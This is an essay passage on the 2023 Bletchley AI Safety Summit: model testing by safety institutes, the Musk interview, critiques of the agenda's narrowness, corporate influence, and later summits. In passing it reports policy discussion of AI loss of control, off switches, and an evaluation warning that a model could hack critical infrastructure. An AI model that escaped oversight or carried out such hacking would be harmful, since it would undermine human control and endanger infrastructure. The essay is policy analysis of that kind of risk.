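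That spring Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the British institute test its forthcoming models. Anthropic had released new models in March without such a test. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that his company's main relationship was with the American institute. His position was inconvenient for the British government but hard to call a breach, because of how governments had divided responsibility at Bletchley.

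The delays were real but not universal, and they eased. TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra (released in February 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart and had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was harder to tell whether its work had made any model safer, because it often did not publish its results or what the companies had done about them.

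In February 2025 the government, by then Labour, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the change as a significant shift. The remit did narrow, as ministers said the institute would no longer concentrate on bias, one of the subjects Sunak had given it. But dangerous weapons and cyber attacks had been central to its work from the start. Labour's promise of compulsory testing also became less of a priority in this period. A party source told the Guardian that the planned AI bill was "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*.

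The institute's technical reputation nonetheless gained it access that other countries lacked. In 2026 Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous to release. According to CEPA, a think tank, the British institute was the only body outside the US that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety. Within a week the institute published an evaluation in which it warned that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

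Mythos also alarmed officials in Washington. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American institute, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026) linked the agreements to concern about Mythos's hacking abilities. All three companies had joined the Bletchley plan two and a half years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the American institute models since 2024, so it now had arrangements with five of the leading developers. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI Join US Government AI Model Testing*.

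The American agreements have the same weakness as the one at Bletchley. They are voluntary, have no basis in statute and do not let the government block a release, as The Next Web pointed out. A later executive order added a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other "trusted partner", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. If companies follow it, the British institute will see those models only after the US government does.

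## The Musk conversation and the charge that the summit was too narrow

At the end of the summit's second day, Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for 40 minutes at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the social network X, had been a guest at Bletchley Park. Critics had complained all week that the summit neglected AI's effect on work, and the headline from the interview was a remark about work.

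According to the FT's report, which The Irish Times republished under licence, Musk called AI the "most disruptive force in history" and said there would "come a point where no job is needed". People could still have a job if they wanted one, he said, "but AI will be able to do everything". The FT's own headline, according to the notes to an FT podcast, was "Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will render all jobs obsolete". The Irish Times version described Musk as telling the "AI safety summit", although the talk took place in a different building after the summit had closed. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank called the talk "ostensibly a distinct event" but a fitting end to the summit, because both put long-term risks first.

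Musk did raise the question of control, saying people should be "quite concerned" about whether AI systems had "some kind of off switch" and wondering what would happen if a software update made friendly machines less friendly. On balance he expected AI to be "a force for good", and even a friend to people like his son, who found it hard to make friends. He congratulated Sunak on inviting China, saying the summit would be "pointless" without it because Chinese developers "would just jump into the lead". When Sunak asked about the government's initiative, apparently the testing plan agreed that day, Musk joked that it would be annoying but said "having a referee is a good thing".

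The FT also reported what Musk stood to gain. He had launched his own AI company, xAI, in July and hoped to use its technology to improve X. Earlier in the year he had signed a letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, which unnamed critics saw as an attempt to gain time to catch up with OpenAI. The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, and the same article notes that Musk had left OpenAI years earlier after clashes over safety. The article's list of companies in the testing plan omits xAI, which had also joined, so the referee Musk welcomed would also oversee his own company.

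The Financial Times wrote in its introduction to that week's politics podcast that Sunak had "played the part of chat show host". Anna Gross, who had reported from Bletchley, joined the presenter, Lucy Fisher, and the columnist Stephen Bush to discuss what the summit had achieved. Others were harsher about the interview. Gill thought the summit was a success but found the conversation "oddly deferential", and objected that Sunak had let Musk's claims about work and friendship go unchallenged on Musk's social media channel. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* but called the interview a "silly decision".

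### Present harms

The complaint that the summit was too narrow combined three separate criticisms: that it neglected the harm AI was already doing, that it left out the people affected, and that it let AI companies help set the agenda. Some critics made only one of them.

More than 100 organisations and individuals made all three criticisms in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), the campaigners' announcement, quotes the letter at length. The signatories wrote that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, while AI's harms were already "felt in the here and now". Their examples included workers sacked by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode, and "discredited predictive policing". They argued that dealing with present harms would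 "lay the foundations" for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss altogether.

Kamala Harris made a similar argument in her London speech on 1 November, the summit's opening day. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Frank took this as a diplomatic version of the campaigners' criticism, though according to Martin, Harris did not entirely dismiss existential risks. As American vice-president, she gave the campaigners' case an official standing that their letter could not.

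The complaint about jobs in the FT came from a guest writer, Kathryn Parsons, founder of the digital skills company Decoded. Before the summit, she regretted that labour issues were missing from the agenda, according to *Kathryn Parsons' FT Op-ed*, a summary by the speakers' agency VBQ Speakers. She cited an estimate that 49 per cent of workers could have at least half their tasks "exposed" to large language models, and wrote that the mass replacement of people by AI "surely counts as a security and societal risk". Exposure in such studies usually means that a model could speed up a task, not that it could replace the worker. Parsons also had a commercial interest, because her company trains other companies' staff. But her point about scope was sound. If frontier models might displace workers on a large scale, that was a risk of frontier AI, and the government had no obvious reason to leave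 it out.

The paper's opinion pages seem to have welcomed a more practical emphasis. *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from the campaign group Connected by Data, introduced the article "In AI, focus on technocrats not terminators" this way: "The FT welcomed the move towards the mundane". That phrasing would suit an editorial, but the newsletter does not identify the author. The same issue lists FT articles on whether the algorithms that allocate organ transplants are fair and on how generative AI was affecting white-collar work, so FT readers could learn about present harms whatever the summit discussed.

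Martin gave the most careful account of the harm a preoccupation with catastrophe might do. A decade or two earlier, he wrote, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11", which never came. They paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that allowed data theft and political interference on an industrial scale. He feared they would make the same mistake with AI, since they can only do so much at once. He still thought existential risk was worth monitoring but objected to the balance of attention, which makes his argument harder to answer than a claim that the danger is imaginary.

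### Who was in the room

The letter's organisers were the TUC (Britain's federation of trade unions), the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. They wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped AI's future.

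The FT was the first to report the campaigners' open letter. Their own list of coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), begins with an FT "exclusive", followed by a letter to the FT's editor that cited the open letter. The list has 49 entries, including coverage by the Guardian, the Daily Mail, CNBC and the BBC's evening news. The exclusive put the campaigners' charge before business readers and officials two days before the summit opened, though it doesn't show that the FT agreed with them.

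The letter's description of the summit as a "closed door event" was broadly accurate. Martin put attendance at only a little over a hundred, and Frank wrote that most of the civil society organisations in town had gathered instead at the British Library, which was hosting a week of public discussions called the AI Fringe. Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public there to follow the debates, and they produced seven recommendations.

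The government replied that it had consulted widely beforehand. In its summary of that work, updated on 31 October, it thanked "voices of civil society" among others and said that their views had shaped the discussions. Connected by Data counted 24 events in all. But the signatories had asked for an "equal seat at the table", and people consulted beforehand cannot answer a minister or chief executive during the meeting.

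A few campaigners did attend. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that had also backed the open letter, was there on both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she told government leaders and AI executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Other civil society guests issued a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for regulation and mentioned software that influences workers' pay and autonomy. "Selective and limited" is therefore a fairer description than "excluded", a word some of the campaigners also used. The civil society guests made much the same arguments as the people outside would have, but there were few of them, and unions had little or no voice.

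### The companies' influence

On 19 October the FT published two very different views from the AI industry. One came from an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* gives the date, and Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* has the fullest quotations. LeCun said that AI's critics wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture is when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control, for instance because only large companies can afford to comply. He thought it was premature to regulate for existential risk when no system could learn as well as a cat, and said that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate".

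LeCun and the campaigners both suspected that talk of extinction suited big companies, but LeCun opposed regulating AI research and development, while the campaigners wanted governments to act on discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. Gizmodo complained that LeCun had ignored the evidence of bias in existing systems. Meta had its own reasons to resist controls, since it was giving away its Llama 2 model. LeCun and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, both made their case at Bletchley. The companies arrived with different views of the danger, which counts against the idea that they had jointly written the agenda.

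The other FT piece that day shows more plausibly how companies might have shaped it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, wrote the piece with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Suleyman's *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), the copy on his own site, proposes an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The panel would be run by scientists and would report regularly on what AI systems could do, their risks, and what was likely to come next, but it would not do its own research or recommend policies. Companies would share information with it voluntarily at first. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted this done before governments "charge head first into over-regulating" a technology they did not understand.

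A week later Sunak proposed a panel modelled on the same climate body, and gave much the same reason for not rushing into legislation. The next day, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was a co-author. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, later chaired one of the summit's roundtables.

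The sequence suggests influence but does not prove it. In September, ministers had made a shared understanding of the risks one of the summit's aims, and the comparison with climate science was obvious. The result also differed from the proposal because participating countries chose the panel's members. The companies clearly gained agreement that understanding the risks should come before law. Campaigners who wanted governments to regulate existing harms had good reason to dislike that order.

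### The government's defence and the roundtables

The summit's defenders argued that frontier risks had no other forum. According to Frank, British officials pointed out that the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI either dealt mainly with other matters or consisted largely of rich countries. Nine of the countries at Bletchley belonged to none of the three: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise treats Bletchley's focus on extreme risks as a complement to wider work at the UN and elsewhere. These are good reasons to hold a meeting on frontier AI, but they do not explain why unions should have been absent from it.

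A narrow agenda may also have made agreement easier. Frank thought countries could easily agree to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, because all the countries at Bletchley had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. But the discussion of cyber security seemed limited to criminals and other non-state attackers, although Washington's main worry was China. Government surveillance, one of the open letter's subjects, would have been at least as awkward. The defenders were probably right that a broader meeting would have struggled to produce a joint text. But the text the summit produced required little of anyone, so agreeing on it was only a modest achievement.

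They could also say that the summit had not ignored present harms. The Bletchley Declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy, and one of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with AI's effects on society. Readers can check this defence against the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of roundtable summaries agreed with the chairs.

Four roundtables covered the risks from misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and the integration of frontier AI into society. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the session on society, whose remit included crime, elections and global inequality. Participants concluded that frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Like Harris, they applied the vocabulary of extinction to harms that were already visible. They wanted governments to use existing laws on privacy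 and liability, and to bring ordinary citizens onto advisory boards.

The critics were right that the summit paid little attention to work. None of the eight summaries contains the words "job", "worker" or "employment", and the nearest references are to "economic opportunities" and skills. Bias comes up once, as a problem that AI might help to solve. Misinformation does not appear by name, although the remit of Schaake's session included election disruption. The government can fairly say that societal harms were on the agenda, but they had only one session in eight, and the harms that the TUC cared about most barely featured.

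The summaries give less support to the claim that the summit was preoccupied with extinction. Participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk" and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight. But they added that nobody could yet rule out such a threat from future models, and they raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development, as Musk's letter had demanded. Participants in another session, for scientists, wanted developers to add "non-removable off switches".

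The roundtable summaries also do not read as if the companies wrote them. Participants in Donelan's session on how developers should behave concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". The scientists warned about concentrated power and thought AI vendors should have to prove their products safe. No company executive chaired a roundtable. But the summaries had no official force, and the UK government said they were not its policy. The companies left with voluntary commitments, which were closer to what they wanted than to what several roundtables had recommended.

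### What the wider press emphasised

Martin's worry about finite effort also applies to journalism, where stories about extinction might crowd out stories about fraud or discrimination. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They came from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the BBC, the Guardian, the Daily Mail and Fox News. The sample excludes subscription sites, including the FT, and ends five months before the summit.

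The average number of articles a month rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it. Using software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, the researchers found that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the sentences from before the launch and 64 per cent of those from after it. The other judged it to be the source in 31 per cent and 67.5 per cent.

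Much of this increase came from specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. Broad or unspecified threats also grew, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. After the launch, fewer than half of the sentences that blamed AI were about such threats. Worries about concrete harms and general alarm rose together, which would be surprising if one had simply displaced the other. The study cannot settle the matter, because the researchers did not measure extinction stories separately, and journalists may have changed their emphasis in response to the summit.

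Ryazanov and colleagues also cite Brennen and colleagues (2019), who found that over 30 years of American and British coverage, ten prominent AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space given to such experts, and that journalists favoured experts from industry over those in universities. The FT's guests in these weeks fit that pattern to some extent. LeCun, Suleyman, Schmidt and Parsons all came from business, while the unions appeared in a news story and on the letters page. But a business newspaper might be expected to lean that way, and four people are too few to characterise its coverage.

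### The wider agendas in Paris and Delhi

The February 2025 summit in Paris had much of the breadth that Bletchley's critics had wanted. It covered subjects from job losses to AI's effect on the climate, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). But the speakers mostly celebrated AI's benefits. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Dozens of governments and companies promised AI that would be open, sustainable and in the "public interest", though experts who spoke to Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* saw no guarantee that these aims would prevail over competing ones.

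The Paris summit complicated both sides' arguments about Bletchley. Critics had assumed that a broader agenda would weaken the companies' hold on the discussion, but it gave executives more room to talk about opportunity. Defenders could cite the British and American refusals to sign the closing declaration as evidence that a broader agenda had made consensus harder. But the declaration had about twice as many signatories as Bletchley's, and the US administration had changed between the two summits. The refusals may have had more to do with the new administration's politics than with the breadth of the agenda.

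India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and organised it around "people, planet and progress". Its title, the AI Impact Summit, left out "safety", as had that of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Martin had predicted in 2023 that countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil would not accept what risked looking like "an Anglo-American discussion", and on that point the critics of Bletchley's guest list had won. The British officials who had said that extreme risks needed their own forum could no longer count on the summits to provide one, and work on those risks depended more on the safety institutes and Bengio's scientific report.
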